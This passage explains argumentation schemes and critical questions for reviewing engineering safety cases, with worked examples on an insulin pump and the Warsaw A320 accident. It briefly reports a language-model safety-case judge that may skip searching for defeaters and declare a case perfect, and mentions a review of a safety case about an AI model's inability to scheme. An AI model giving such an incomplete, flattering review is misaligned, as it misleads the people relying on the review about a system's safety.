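# Argumentation schemes and critical questions in the review of safety cases

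## What argumentation schemes and critical questions are

An argumentation scheme is a reusable pattern of everyday inference, such as accepting a claim because an expert made it, or identifying an animal from its footprint. The pattern has slots for premises and a conclusion, and an argument that fills them properly gives a provisional reason to accept the conclusion. Every scheme comes with critical questions, each about one way that arguments of that pattern tend to fail.

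Philosophers developed the schemes for ordinary arguments. A safety case is a written argument in which developers try to show that a system, such as an aircraft or a medical device, is safe enough to use. Safety cases consist largely of the same kind of fallible inference as ordinary arguments, so the schemes suit them too.

### An argument from 400 tests

Take a pump that gives insulin to a person with diabetes. Too much insulin at once can push blood sugar dangerously low, so the pump must keep every single dose at or below a set maximum. Its developer argues:

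> In 400 tests the pump never exceeded the maximum dose. Therefore it never will.

The example comes from Pattabiraman's university lecture slides, *Safety Critical Systems*, which list 400 successful tests as one of three items of evidence that an insulin pump does not exceed its maximum single dose.

An argument is deductively valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. The developer's argument is not deductively valid, because the 401st dose might follow a combination of blood sugar reading and previous dose that no tester tried. Pattabiraman notes more generally that testing may miss accidents because they are rare, and that nobody can demonstrate by testing that a system meets a "shall not" requirement.

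Still, the argument has some worth. A pump that often overdosed its user would probably have done so at least once in 400 tests, so the absence of an overdose is a reason to trust the pump more. How much more depends on statistics and on how the testers chose their tests.

The same slides contain a stricter argument, about the last lines of the pump's dose program. Those lines set any dose below a minimum to zero and reduce any dose above the maximum to the maximum. Suppose the program still finishes with a dose above the maximum. If the last lines changed the dose, it is now either zero or exactly the maximum. If they didn't, it was already between the two limits. Both cases contradict the supposition, so the code as written cannot command an overdose. This argument is deductive, but it covers only the dose that the software computes, not a motor that pushes out too much insulin or a nurse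 who types in the wrong maximum.

Most safety arguments likewise contain some strict reasoning but fall short of proof as a whole. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls the steps that fall short "inductive", as opposed to deductive, and expects them to give strong but not conclusive support for their claims.

### Safety cases, claims and steps

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The wider term "assurance case" also covers security and other properties. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Safety cases have since spread to rail, cars, aviation, medicine and defence.

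A claim is a statement that the developer presents as true. Evidence is the material the developer offers to support a claim, such as a test report or a code analysis. A step is one inference from stated premises or evidence to the claim they support. The claim reached in one step can be a premise in the step above it.

Many developers draw this structure in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. A parallelogram holds a strategy, meaning a description of the inference between a goal and the goals beneath it. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to an item of evidence. The pump argument needs four boxes, from top to bottom:

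- Goal G1: "The pump never delivers a single dose above the maximum."
- Strategy S1: "Argument from test results."
- Goal G2: "In 400 tests, no dose exceeded the maximum."
- Solution Sn1: "Dose test report."

Each box has an arrow to the one below. The arrows point from a claim to its support, so the reasoning runs upwards. The four boxes represent only two steps of reasoning. The first, from the report to G2, is small, because it goes from a document to what happened in the laboratory. The second, from G2 to G1, is much larger, because it goes from 400 past doses to every future one. The strategy box is there to explain this second step.

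In a complete safety case, these boxes would sit low in a much larger tree. The infusion pump example that Hawkins works through starts from the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and splits it by hazard into low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. A claim about maximum dose would belong under low blood sugar. Further boxes record the context, such as which pump the developer means and what counts as routine use. SCSC points out that GSN only documents an argument that someone asserts, and that using it does not establish that the argument is true.

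### Presumptive arguments and their questions

An argument is presumptive when people may accept its conclusion for now but must withdraw it if a good objection appears. Someone who accepts that the pump is safe because of 400 tests should hold that conclusion in this way. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002), a conference paper on drawing such arguments with software, treats presumptive argument as a third type beside deductive and inductive argument. Safety engineers seldom make this distinction. They tend to use "inductive" for anything short of proof, so much of what they call inductive counts as presumptive in the literature on schemes.

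The same paper illustrates a scheme with two hikers in Banff. One of them points at some tracks and concludes that a bear has passed along the trail. The pattern is argument from sign, and it has three slots:

- A particular fact, A, is true in this situation.
- When A is true in this kind of situation, B is generally true as well.
- Therefore B is true in this situation.

Pranksters might have planted the tracks. Without any indication of pranksters, though, the hikers do well to assume a bear and proceed carefully.

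The pump argument fits the same slots. A is the run of 400 clean tests and B is the claim that the pump keeps to its maximum. Filling in the middle line takes some work, because the developer never stated it. It would be something like "a pump that keeps to its maximum in 400 tests of this kind generally keeps to it in use". Once that sentence is on paper, the obvious thing to ask is what "of this kind" means. (The argument also fits another pattern, in which people search for a problem, find none and conclude that there is none. The choice of pattern matters because it brings different questions with it.)

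Godden and Walton (2007) say in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* that a good critical question should test whether an argument's premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion or sufficient for it. It should do this by probing a common way in which arguments of that scheme go wrong. For the pump, a reviewer might ask whether the testers measured the doses correctly (acceptability), whether they tested the software that patients will actually use (relevance) and whether the tests included faulty sensor readings (sufficiency).

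The argument fails if any one of these questions has a bad answer. It may still fail if all the answers are good, because the list covers only the usual failures and this pump may have an unusual one. In Godden and Walton's terms, the questions give conditions that are individually necessary but not jointly sufficient.

The critical questions are separate from the scheme for practical reasons. A logician could turn each question into an extra premise ("the tests included faulty sensor readings") and have a single, longer pattern. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* tries this with the scheme for expert opinion and concludes that the longer version would technically work just as well. But a short scheme shows what gives the argument its force, and a separate list of questions helps people who sense that something is wrong but cannot think what to ask.

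### Three kinds of defeater

Reviewers use critical questions to decide where to look for weaknesses in an argument. A weakness they find is a defeater, which is a reason that weakens the argument by attacking a premise, the link from premises to conclusion, or the conclusion itself. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) write the underlying form of inference as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S, T and so on are defeaters, of which nobody ever has the full list.

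An undermining defeater attacks a premise. Suppose the test script compared each dose with a maximum that was set too high. Some of the doses in the 400 tests reported as clean may then have been overdoses. The pump might still be safe, but the developer can no longer use the report to show that it is. Goodenough and colleagues list a faulty method of judging success among the typical defeaters for test results.

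An undercutting defeater accepts the premise but challenges its link to the conclusion. Suppose the testers did everything properly, but always with a working blood sugar sensor. It is still true that 400 tests produced no overdose, but that gives little reason to believe the pump would behave either well or badly with a broken sensor. SCSC's guidance gives the example of a car doing 80 miles an hour. One would conclude that the driver is breaking the speed limit, until one learns that the road is private.

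A rebutting defeater attacks the conclusion directly. Because the developer wrote that the pump will never exceed its maximum dose, a single hospital record of it delivering twice that dose is enough to show that the claim is false, however good the tests were.

The wording of a premise can change which kind of defeater a reviewer has found. Suppose the 400 tests used an earlier version of the software. If the developer wrote "this pump passed 400 tests", the premise is false and the finding undermines it. If the wording was instead "version 1 passed 400 tests", the premise is true, and the finding challenges the inference from version 1 to version 2. The developer can repair either argument in much the same way, by testing version 2 or showing that the change cannot affect the dose, so reviewers need not spend long deciding which kind of defeater it is.

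The labels also vary between authors. Goodenough and colleagues take rebutting and undercutting defeaters from the philosopher John Pollock and undermining ones from Henry Prakken, who works on artificial intelligence and law. SCSC's advice to reviewers uses "rebuttal" and "undercutting" in roughly Pollock's sense. But its guidance on drawing challenges into a GSN diagram uses the same two words to show whether the challenger offers a supported counter-argument or only an item of counter-evidence. SCSC acknowledges the mismatch in the standard and leaves it for the next version.

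Goodenough and colleagues propose scoring confidence in a claim by counting how many defeaters a reviewer has identified and how many of those have been ruled out. If the reviewer has identified four and ruled out two, confidence is 2/4. They don't reduce this to 1/2 or 0.5, because the figure records how many doubts people have raised and how many remain, not the probability that the pump is safe. On its own, the count gives trivial and grave doubts equal weight, and a reviewer who looks for only one doubt can reach 1/1 by ruling it out.

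Reviewers can also take undercutting too far, because someone with enough imagination can always think of another circumstance in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. SCSC therefore advises them to use judgement, so that they do not demand a deductive proof that no developer could supply.

### Where the schemes come from

Lists of standard argument patterns go back to Aristotle and Cicero. In the twentieth century, Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca revived the idea in *The New Rhetoric*, which described many of the fallible arguments that influence real discussions. The current format comes from Arthur Hastings's 1963 doctoral thesis. For each pattern, Hastings set out the premises and conclusion, wrote one premise as the general rule linking the others to the conclusion, and added a set of critical questions. Hastings based the linking rule on the "warrant" in the philosopher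 Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which also influenced the design of GSN, a notation for safety case diagrams.

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who died in 2020, did most to build the approach up. Walton's *Argumentation Schemes for Presumptive Reasoning* (1996) gave 25 schemes in Hastings's format. *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), which Walton wrote with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, extended the catalogue to about 60 main schemes, many with variants. Visser, Lawrence and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating Argument Schemes*, a paper that Walton co-wrote, describe its division into three families:

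| Family | Subdivisions | A step in a safety case that might belong here |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Deductive, inductive, practical (from goals to actions), abductive (from facts to an explanation) | The pump passed its tests, so it will keep to its maximum dose |
| Source-based arguments | From a person's position to know, from commitment, attacks on credibility, from popular acceptance | An independent assessor judged the alarm adequate, so it is |
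| Applying rules to cases | From cases, from rules with exceptions, from verbal classification, chains that connect rules and cases | This risk meets the standard's definition of "tolerable", so it is tolerable |

Walton and co-authors called this division a provisional hypothesis because it rests on contested notions such as knowledge and causation. Other scholars classify schemes differently, and one Dutch school of argumentation theory uses only three basic schemes. Godden and Walton do not see these differences as a problem, and hold that a classification can be judged only by how well it serves its purpose.

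A catalogue of everyday arguments may not suit the review of safety cases. Visser and colleagues applied the 60 schemes to the first televised debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016. They found 81 arguments from example but only three from expert opinion and one from ignorance, in which a speaker concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. A safety case relies heavily on expert judgement and on searches that found nothing, so its mix of arguments looks very different. Safety engineers have drawn up ten schemes of their own.

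### Two uses of a scheme

A developer can use a scheme as a template when writing an argument. Empty slots show what the argument still lacks, such as the pump argument's missing line about tests "of this kind". The developer can also ask the critical questions before anyone else does. This fits Hawkins's recommended procedure, in which the developer stops after each new level of the argument, looks for challenges to it and deals with them before adding the next level.

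A reviewer starts from the finished argument and works back to the schemes behind it. *In memoriam Douglas N. Walton* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the use of schemes Walton tended to stress most. The reviewer finds the scheme a step seems to follow, checks that the step fills the scheme's slots, and then goes through the critical questions to see whether any defeats or weakens the step.

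Reviewers need such a prompt because a safety case encourages agreement by opening with the claim that the system is safe and then presenting support for it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, warn that the human judgement on which a case depends is fallible and prone to confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what supports a view and overlooking what does not. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the aircraft would not have been lost if the case had been prepared with proper skill and care.

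The questions also make criticism more useful. SCSC advises reviewers to name the particular fault, such as a lack of coverage, because a developer can do little with the comment "insufficient argument". A reviewer who reports that none of the 400 tests involved a faulty sensor tells the developer which tests to run next.

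## A review procedure and ten schemes made for safety engineering

A reviewer can apply critical questions to a safety case one step at a time. The procedure has six stages:

1. Isolate one step, meaning a claim and whatever the developer offers directly in support of it.
2. Write out the premises and the conclusion as full sentences.
3. Assign the step a scheme.
4. Ask each of the scheme's critical questions.
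5. Record every answer, together with the evidence for it.
6. Treat each answer as the conclusion of a new step with its own scheme, and return to stage 2.

### The procedure applied to one step

In the earlier insulin pump example, the developer infers from 400 clean tests that the pump never exceeds its maximum dose. At stage 2, the reviewer writes out the premise and the conclusion, and adds the developer's unstated premise that the tests resemble real use.

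The reviewer should mark this extra premise as an addition. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a format for recording the reasoning of AI agents, with separate labels for what an author stated, what the author supplied when asked and what the evaluator reconstructed. They point out that a reconstruction improves only the evaluator's version of the argument. If a reviewer adds a sensible premise without marking it and then finds the step sound, the developer's own argument still lacks that premise.

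Suppose the reviewer assigns the scheme "argument from verification testing", which has two critical questions. The first is how rigorous the testing was. The test plan includes no faulty sensor readings, so the reviewer records a defeater. The second is whether the testers did their work properly. The developer replies that the team has tested pumps for ten years. The developer is inferring the quality of these tests from the team's experience, so stage 6 applies to this reply.

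Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) offer a ready-made form for the record at stage 5 in *Defeater Cards*. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and arranged them on a card. The card has fields for the affected claim, the rationale, the reviewers' expertise, the response, any remaining risk and a status such as open or mitigated. In one example, a drone must detect other aircraft, but its sensors can disagree in glare or partial cloud, and it may then miss an obstacle. The card lists a fix that is not available on all airframes, and the status is open.

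Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", and they expect the card to lead people to explain how the failure would happen. They have tried the card on two case studies but have not yet run user studies. The card has no field for a scheme or a critical question, so a reviewer following the six stages would have to add one.

### Where the questions may stop

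Every answer can become a new step, so the procedure has no natural end. A reviewer can stop at something they can inspect directly. For example, a reviewer who doubts that the team ran 400 tests can open the log and count them. A bad answer also ends a line of questioning, because more questions won't help until the developer changes the argument.

Other branches end in an assumption. OMG, a software standards body, has drafted a data format for assurance cases in which an author can flag a claim as "assumed" or as "needsSupport". "Assumed" means that the author takes the claim as true without further argument. The reviewer then has no more support to examine, but can still object that the assumption is a poor one. "NeedsSupport" means that the argument is unfinished, so the reviewer should expect to return to it.

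The reviewer needs a standard for deciding which remaining doubts are acceptable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review that used Assurance 2.0, a method that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. By this standard, the same doubt can matter in one case and not in another. Suppose the instrument that measured the pump's doses might read 5% low. The reviewer can accept this doubt if the largest dose measured in 400 tests was half the limit, but if it was 98% of the limit, the true dose may have exceeded it.

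Chang and Chang give four stopping points: accept the claim with qualifications, reject it, defer it and name the missing evidence, or stop because further exchange brings little that is new. They relate these to a result in statistics, the sequential probability ratio test. Score each piece of evidence by how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false, and multiply the scores as they come in. Let α be the tolerable chance of accepting a false claim and β the tolerable chance of rejecting a true one. Then:

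- accept when the product reaches (1 − β)/α
- reject when it falls to β/(1 − α)
- otherwise, keep asking.

With α at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the reviewer accepts at 90 and rejects at about 0.1. Cutting α to 0.001 raises the acceptance threshold to 900. The rule needs the fewest pieces of evidence on average for given error rates, but only if the pieces are independent. Answers in a safety review often come from the same team and rarely have probabilities attached, so few reviewers could run the calculation. The rule still supports the ordinary practice of asking more questions where a wrong acceptance would do more harm.

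Time and money also limit how far reviewers go. The DeepMind review examined a published argument that one AI model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It took six people about a day a week for three months. Two of them checked the logic of every element, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) want software to help because people carry out such reviews by hand and the expertise is expensive.

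### Yuan and Kelly's ten schemes

At stage 3 the reviewer needs a list of schemes to choose from. Yuan and Kelly (2011), both at the University of York, drew up ten from the safety engineering literature in their paper *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*. Kelly had earlier written a step-by-step method for reviewing assurance arguments, which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group later added to the GSN standard. In *Argument-based approach to computer system safety engineering*, Yuan and Kelly (2012) again present ten schemes and add a model of review as a structured dialogue.

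In the table, a fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of causes that can lead to a hazard. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program matches its specification. Verification testing runs a program to check it against its specification, whereas validation testing checks how it works in operating conditions.

| Scheme | Premises | Conclusion | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
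| Hazard avoidance | The developer has addressed all identified hazards of system X | X is acceptably safe | 1. How complete is the list of hazards? 2. How accurate is the account of each hazard? 3. Are the controls adequate? |
| Functional decomposition | All safety-related functions of X are safe; no functions interact hazardously | X is acceptably safe | 1. Is the list of safety-related functions complete? |
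| Probabilistic fault tree analysis | A fault tree gives hazard H the probability p | The probability of H is p | 1. Does the tree represent the causes of H accurately? 2. Are the root causes independent? 3. Is the failure probability for each root cause accurate? 4. Does historical evidence support the result? |
| Historical data | Source S gives the past rate of event E; under some standard, that rate counts as category P, such as "improbable" | The future likelihood of E is P | 1. How credible is S? 2. Does S agree with other sources? 3. Does the rate really amount to P? 4. How well does the past represent the future? 5. Have any changes made the past data invalid? |
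| Formal verification | Formal verification shows that X conforms to its safety specification | X conforms to its safety specification | 1. Did the analysts perform the verification properly? |
| Verification testing | Testing shows that X meets its safety specification | X meets its safety specification | 1. How rigorous was the testing? 2. Did the testers perform it properly? |
| Validation testing | Validation testing shows that X is safe | X is safe | 1. How accurately do the test conditions reflect real use? 2. Is the testing statistically significant? 3. Did the testers perform it properly? |
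| Diverse evidence | Several items of evidence each support claim C | C is true | 1. Are the items independent of each other? |
| Redundancy | X has replicas to ensure reliability | X is reliable | 1. Is the specification that the replicas share correct? 2. Does each replica have a different design? |
| Development process | The team used a standard process for activity A | The team carried out A properly | 1. Does the process apply to this situation? 2. Do the developers have enough experience? 3. Were there time or cost constraints? |

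Hazard avoidance and functional decomposition usually appear near the top of a safety case, and they are alternative ways of dividing up the same claim. Yuan and Kelly illustrate functional decomposition with an aircraft engine controller. Its developer argues that fuel management, the thrust reverser and communication with the airframe each operate safely, and that they do not interact hazardously. The other schemes are mostly used lower down, closer to the evidence.

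Several premises in the table nearly contain their conclusions. If validation testing "shows that X is safe", then X is safe and there is nothing left to question. Yuan and Kelly avoid this in their own example of verification testing, where the premise is that 400 tests produced no dose above the maximum. Reviewers should likewise write the premise as the result alone, so that readers can see the inference.

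In their example of a development process, the premise is that the team carried out all the insulin pump's tests under a guide to "Integrity Testing of Porous Medical Packages". The first critical question simply asks whether the process applies to the situation, which is enough to expose a likely problem. The guide's title suggests that it concerns packaging, and it is hard to see what it could contribute to a test of insulin doses.

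### The insulin pump and its eight hazards

Yuan and Kelly apply the hazard avoidance scheme to a portable insulin pump from a software engineering textbook. A hazard analysis of the pump found eight hazards:

1. insulin overdose
2. insulin underdose
3. power failure from an exhausted battery
4. electrical interference with other medical equipment
5. parts of the machine breaking off in the body
6. infection from introducing the machine
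7. poor contact of the sensor and actuator
8. an allergic reaction to the materials or the insulin.

The argument has eight premises, each stating that the developer has addressed one of these hazards. The conclusion is that the pump is acceptably safe to operate.

To answer the question about completeness, the reviewer looks for a ninth hazard. A battery that overheats and burns the user would be one, because the list mentions batteries only as a source of power failure. The developer might reply that the battery cannot get hot enough, and the reviewer would then examine that reply as a new step. If the developer has no reply, the premises could all be true even if the pump is unsafe.

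When asking the question about accuracy, a reviewer might notice that the eight items are of different kinds. An overdose directly threatens the patient. An exhausted battery does harm mainly by causing an underdose, because the insulin stops, and a badly connected sensor could cause either. The hazards therefore need checking together. Suppose the developer addresses overdose with the 400 tests, all run with a working sensor, and addresses poor contact with a stronger adhesive. Each premise looks reasonable alone, but nobody has examined what dose the pump gives when the adhesive fails.

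The third question, whether the controls are adequate, leads to further steps in the argument. For overdose, the developer could offer both the 400 tests and a formal verification that the software never computes a dose above the maximum. This is an argument from diverse evidence, and its only critical question is whether the items of evidence are independent. Yuan and Kelly regard evidence as more strongly independent when it rests on different underlying theories. The proof and the tests meet that criterion, because only testing involves running the program. But Yuan and Kelly also warn that items of evidence lose their independence if they rely on the same incorrect data. Here both compare the dose with the same stored maximum, so neither will reveal the error if that maximum is too high for the patient.

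### What was missing at Warsaw

Yuan and Kelly use an aircraft accident to show why the completeness question matters. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the sequence of events. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the aircraft's logic blocked both reverse thrust from the engines and the ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings to slow the aircraft. The logic allowed reverse thrust only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed. It allowed the spoilers either under the same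 condition or when wheel speed was above 72 knots on both sides. The crew could not override the logic. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down, and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

The logic was a safety measure, because deploying these devices in the air can be dangerous. A hazard list for the aircraft might therefore contain "spoilers or reversers deploy in flight", with the landing-gear condition as its control. The developer would then have a good answer to the question about adequate controls for that hazard. To satisfy the completeness question, the list would also need the opposite failure, in which the devices stay locked when the aircraft is already on the ground. The landing-gear condition that controlled the first hazard caused this one. For every safeguard that blocks an action, a reviewer can routinely ask what happens if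 it blocks the action when someone needs it.

Yuan and Kelly, following the same textbook, attribute the accident to an undiscovered hazard that led to an error in the specification. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw instead named the crew's decisions and actions as the cause, and said that the aircraft's design features also affected those actions. The crew landed about 20 knots faster than the recommended speed for the aircraft's weight, with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, although they could still have abandoned the landing. One wheel touched down first because they had banked the aircraft to counter the crosswind. But the commission also recommended that the manufacturer look into an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers.

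The accident clearly illustrates an incomplete hazard list, but it is weak evidence that asking "How complete is the list?" would have prevented anything. To find the missing hazard, a reviewer would still have had to think of an aircraft down on one wheel, on a wet runway, with its spoilers locked.

### Answers that rest on experience

Yuan and Kelly say a developer could defend the completeness of a hazard list by pointing to standard techniques and the engineers' experience. They also appeal to experience for four more of the ten schemes: functional decomposition, formal verification, verification testing and validation testing. For the last three, they call the answer an argument from authority.

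None of the ten schemes fits an answer such as "the testers have ten years' experience". Yuan and Kelly include Walton's scheme for expert opinion, with its six critical questions, but only to introduce the idea of a scheme. They mention "argument from developers' experience" only as a possible addition. A reviewer given this answer must therefore take questions from the general catalogue, such as whether the experience was in this field and whether anything besides the testers' word supports the claim.

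The reviewer should also check whether the answer addresses the question. Experience makes it more likely that the testers followed their procedures, so it is some evidence that they performed the tests properly, but it is weak evidence that the tests were rigorous. To assess rigor, Yuan and Kelly suggest measures of coverage, such as whether the tests exercised every branch of the program, which a reviewer can check without relying on anyone's reputation.

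### Narrow schemes and general ones

Most of the ten schemes are special cases of patterns that Walton described for ordinary argument, although Yuan and Kelly do not match them one by one. Validation testing and development process are both arguments from sign. In the first, good behaviour under test is the sign of safety, and in the second, the use of a standard process is the sign of careful work. Historical data is a generalisation from past cases to future ones. Hazard avoidance includes an argument from ignorance, since it relies on the analysts having found no further hazards.

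The narrower versions save the reviewer some thinking. For an argument from sign, Walton's general question is how strongly the sign is correlated with what it indicates, and someone reviewing a pump has to work out what that means for the pump. With the validation testing scheme, the reviewer can start by comparing the test conditions with real use, and can ask the developer for a document that describes both. An engineer who has never read argumentation theory could use that scheme's question without adapting it.

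The drawback of the ten schemes is their limited range. They cover a developer's technical case for a computer system, though Yuan and Kelly think about half would also suit systems without computers. They do not cover an assessor's opinion, a comparison with another product or the decision to put a system into use. A reviewer with only these ten might force such a step into the nearest pattern and ask the wrong questions, or leave it unexamined. The short question lists carry a similar risk. Formal verification, for example, has just one question, which does not cover whether the specification was right. A sensible compromise is to try the ten first and turn to Walton's catalogue when none fits.

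Yuan and Kelly based the schemes on published literature and textbook examples, and their 2011 paper reports no trial with reviewers. The paper shows that the schemes can describe safety arguments, but not whether they help people find faults.

### Recording which questions have answers

Reviewers who write down their answers to critical questions can also count them. Chang and Chang's TRACE format, from July 2026, includes a score for critical-question coverage, which is the share of applicable questions that have been answered. They demonstrate it on the argument that schools should fund music programmes to raise maths scores, because pupils who take music lessons do better at maths. The argument uses two schemes, one from correlation to cause and one from consequences to action. Its coverage is zero because none of the critical questions for either scheme has been answered.

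Like the count of defeaters that Goodenough and colleagues proposed, this ratio gives serious and trivial items equal weight. The schemes for hazard avoidance, diverse evidence, formal verification and verification testing have seven questions in total. A developer who answers all of them except the one about the completeness of the hazard list scores 6/7, or 86%, but may have missed a fatal hazard. A damaging answer, such as "we never tested a faulty sensor", still counts as an answer.

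Chang and Chang say that TRACE scores measure compliance with a declared policy, not the quality of reasoning. The record also lists the questions the author dodged and those that defeat the argument, and a reviewer would learn more from that list than from the score. They designed TRACE to control when an AI agent may store a memory or act on a plan, so using it for safety cases would mean adapting it. They have specified a benchmark for it but have no performance results yet.

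Other recent proposals use language models for some of the reviewing. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) sets out how a model could review a GSN safety case against criteria from the GSN standard. Under the criterion for criticism and defeat, the model first lists issues, each tied to a labelled box in the diagram, and later looks for defeaters. But if it initially finds no issues, it may skip the remaining work and explain why the case is perfect. This is a problem because a case with no obvious issues is the kind that most needs a search for defeaters. A fixed list of critical questions would make the model search for defeaters even when it initially finds no issues.

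Counting defeaters can also encourage what Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out or misclassifies defeaters, or records mainly minor ones, to make its case look robust. Their card makes each entry easier to check, but they accept that it does not remove this risk. Coverage scores have the same weakness if the developer chooses the schemes, since a scheme with fewer questions is easier to complete.

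## Assigning a scheme to a step, and how often reviewers agree

Many of the 60 or so main schemes in Walton's catalogue are very similar, so two careful reviewers at stage 3 of the procedure can choose different schemes for the same step and then ask different questions.

### The Argument Scheme Key

Visser and colleagues wrote an Argument Scheme Key that works like the keys biologists use to identify plants. Each of its 60 entries offers two statements about the argument. The reviewer picks the one that fits, which leads either to another entry or to the name of a scheme.

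Suppose the step is "An independent assessor judged the alarm adequate, so it is adequate." The reviewer makes five choices:

1. The argument relies on a source's opinion or character (entry 1).
2. It is about the source's opinion, not their character (entry 2).
3. It starts from an opinion that already exists (entry 9).
4. The source is a specific individual, not a general group (entry 11).
5. The source is an expert in the subject (entry 12).

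The result is argument from expert opinion. If the source had been a technician who heard the alarm go off, the reviewer would have made the fifth choice differently and, after one more choice, reached argument from witness testimony.

Lawrence, Visser and Reed built the key into OVA, a web-based program for diagramming arguments (*An Online Annotation Assistant for Argument Schemes*, 2019). The program shows one entry at a time and records the user's choices in order. Two reviewers who disagree could compare their records to find the entry where their choices first differed.

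### When no scheme fits

Every path through the key ends in a scheme, so a reviewer who follows it mechanically will find a label for anything. For example, the insulin pump's proof from its code showed that the program cannot command an overdose. The proof relies on a chain of reasoning, and its conclusion is something to accept. It does not rely on a source, recommend an action, appeal to values or classify anything, so the key leads to "argument from gradualism". In that scheme, a speaker brings an audience to a conclusion by small increments, and its critical questions are useless for checking a proof. Before accepting a label, the reviewer should check that the step fills the scheme's slots.

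When Visser and colleagues labelled the inferences in the Clinton–Trump debate, their annotators could mark an inference as "default inference" if it matched none of the 60 schemes. They did so for 14 of the 505 inferences. Some of the 14 were probably not inferences. For example, Donald Trump said that he was opening a building on Pennsylvania Avenue, "so" he would get there one way or another, and earlier analysts had apparently taken the "so" as a sign of reasoning. In other cases a speaker was clearly giving a reason, but nobody could tell what kind. Visser and colleagues also accept that the catalogue is incomplete.

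If a step in a safety case diagram fits no scheme, the reviewer can first check whether its box merely rewords the claim above it. Such a box gives no reason for the claim, and the reviewer can say so. Next, the reviewer can check whether the box merges two inferences and so needs splitting, with a label for each half. If the step still fits nothing, it is better to leave it unlabelled than to force it into a scheme. The reviewer can then use Godden and Walton's general tests to check whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient.

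### What a kappa of 0.723 means

Two trained annotators each labelled 55% of the inferences in the debate, using a flowchart that Visser and colleagues later developed into the key. They assigned one of the 60 schemes to 491 inferences. About 52 inferences, or 10.2%, received labels from both annotators, and Cohen's kappa for these was 0.723.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people after a correction for chance. If A is the share of items on which they agree and C is the share on which they would agree by luck, then

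κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

The published scheme counts give an estimate of C. The annotators used "argument from example" for 81 of the 505 inferences, or 16%. Two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would both choose "example" 0.16 × 0.16 = 2.6% of the time. Summing this product over all labels gives a C of about 0.07. With a kappa of 0.723, A is then 0.723 × 0.93 + 0.07, or about 0.74. So the annotators chose different labels for roughly one inference in four, or 13 of the 52.

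A common convention classes a kappa of 0.723 as "substantial" agreement, but one mismatch in four may not reassure a safety reviewer. The sample is also small, at 52 inferences. This gives kappa a 95% margin of error of about ±0.13, so the true rate of disagreement could be as low as one in seven or higher than one in three.

### Weaker results from other studies

Most other studies found lower agreement. Visser and colleagues report that Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2016), who used a different set of schemes, got a kappa of only 0.1 from non-experts with minimal training. More training and better guidelines raised it to 0.307. Lindahl, Borin and Rouces (2019) also found low agreement on Swedish newspaper editorials. Using fewer schemes does not guarantee high agreement either. Song and colleagues (2014) used only three broad schemes, and their kappas ranged from 0.364 to 0.848.

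Hans Hansen and Douglas Walton had six people sort 256 arguments from an Ontario election into 14 schemes and a "none of the above" category. According to *A Decision Tree for Annotating Argumentation Scheme Corpora* (Lawrence, Visser and colleagues, 2020), the four non-experts, and sometimes the two experts, could not tell which of two similar schemes a newspaper report contained. In one, the arguer accuses an opponent of holding inconsistent positions. In the other, the arguer also uses that inconsistency to attack the opponent's character, for example by calling them a hypocrite. The paper recommends using the more general label, here inconsistency, unless the personal attack is beyond doubt.

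In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two annotators labelled the type of the first, last and main argument in each legal submission, with kappas of 0.48, 0.49 and 0.42. They also counted the arguments in each submission, but their counts matched in only one of 50 cases because one annotator drew the boundaries of an argument more broadly than the other.

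These studies differ in their schemes, texts, training and guidelines, so they cannot show how much of the higher figure is due to the flowchart. But the improvement that Musi and colleagues saw suggests that some of the disagreement comes from poor preparation, which an organisation that reviews safety cases could address.

### Wagemans's Periodic Table of Arguments

Jean Wagemans, an argumentation scholar at the University of Amsterdam, took a different approach and derived a complete set of types from three distinctions:

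- **Subject or predicate.** "The valve passed its tests, so it is reliable" says two things about one subject, so it is a predicate argument. "Valve A is reliable, so valve B is" says one thing about two subjects, so it is a subject argument.
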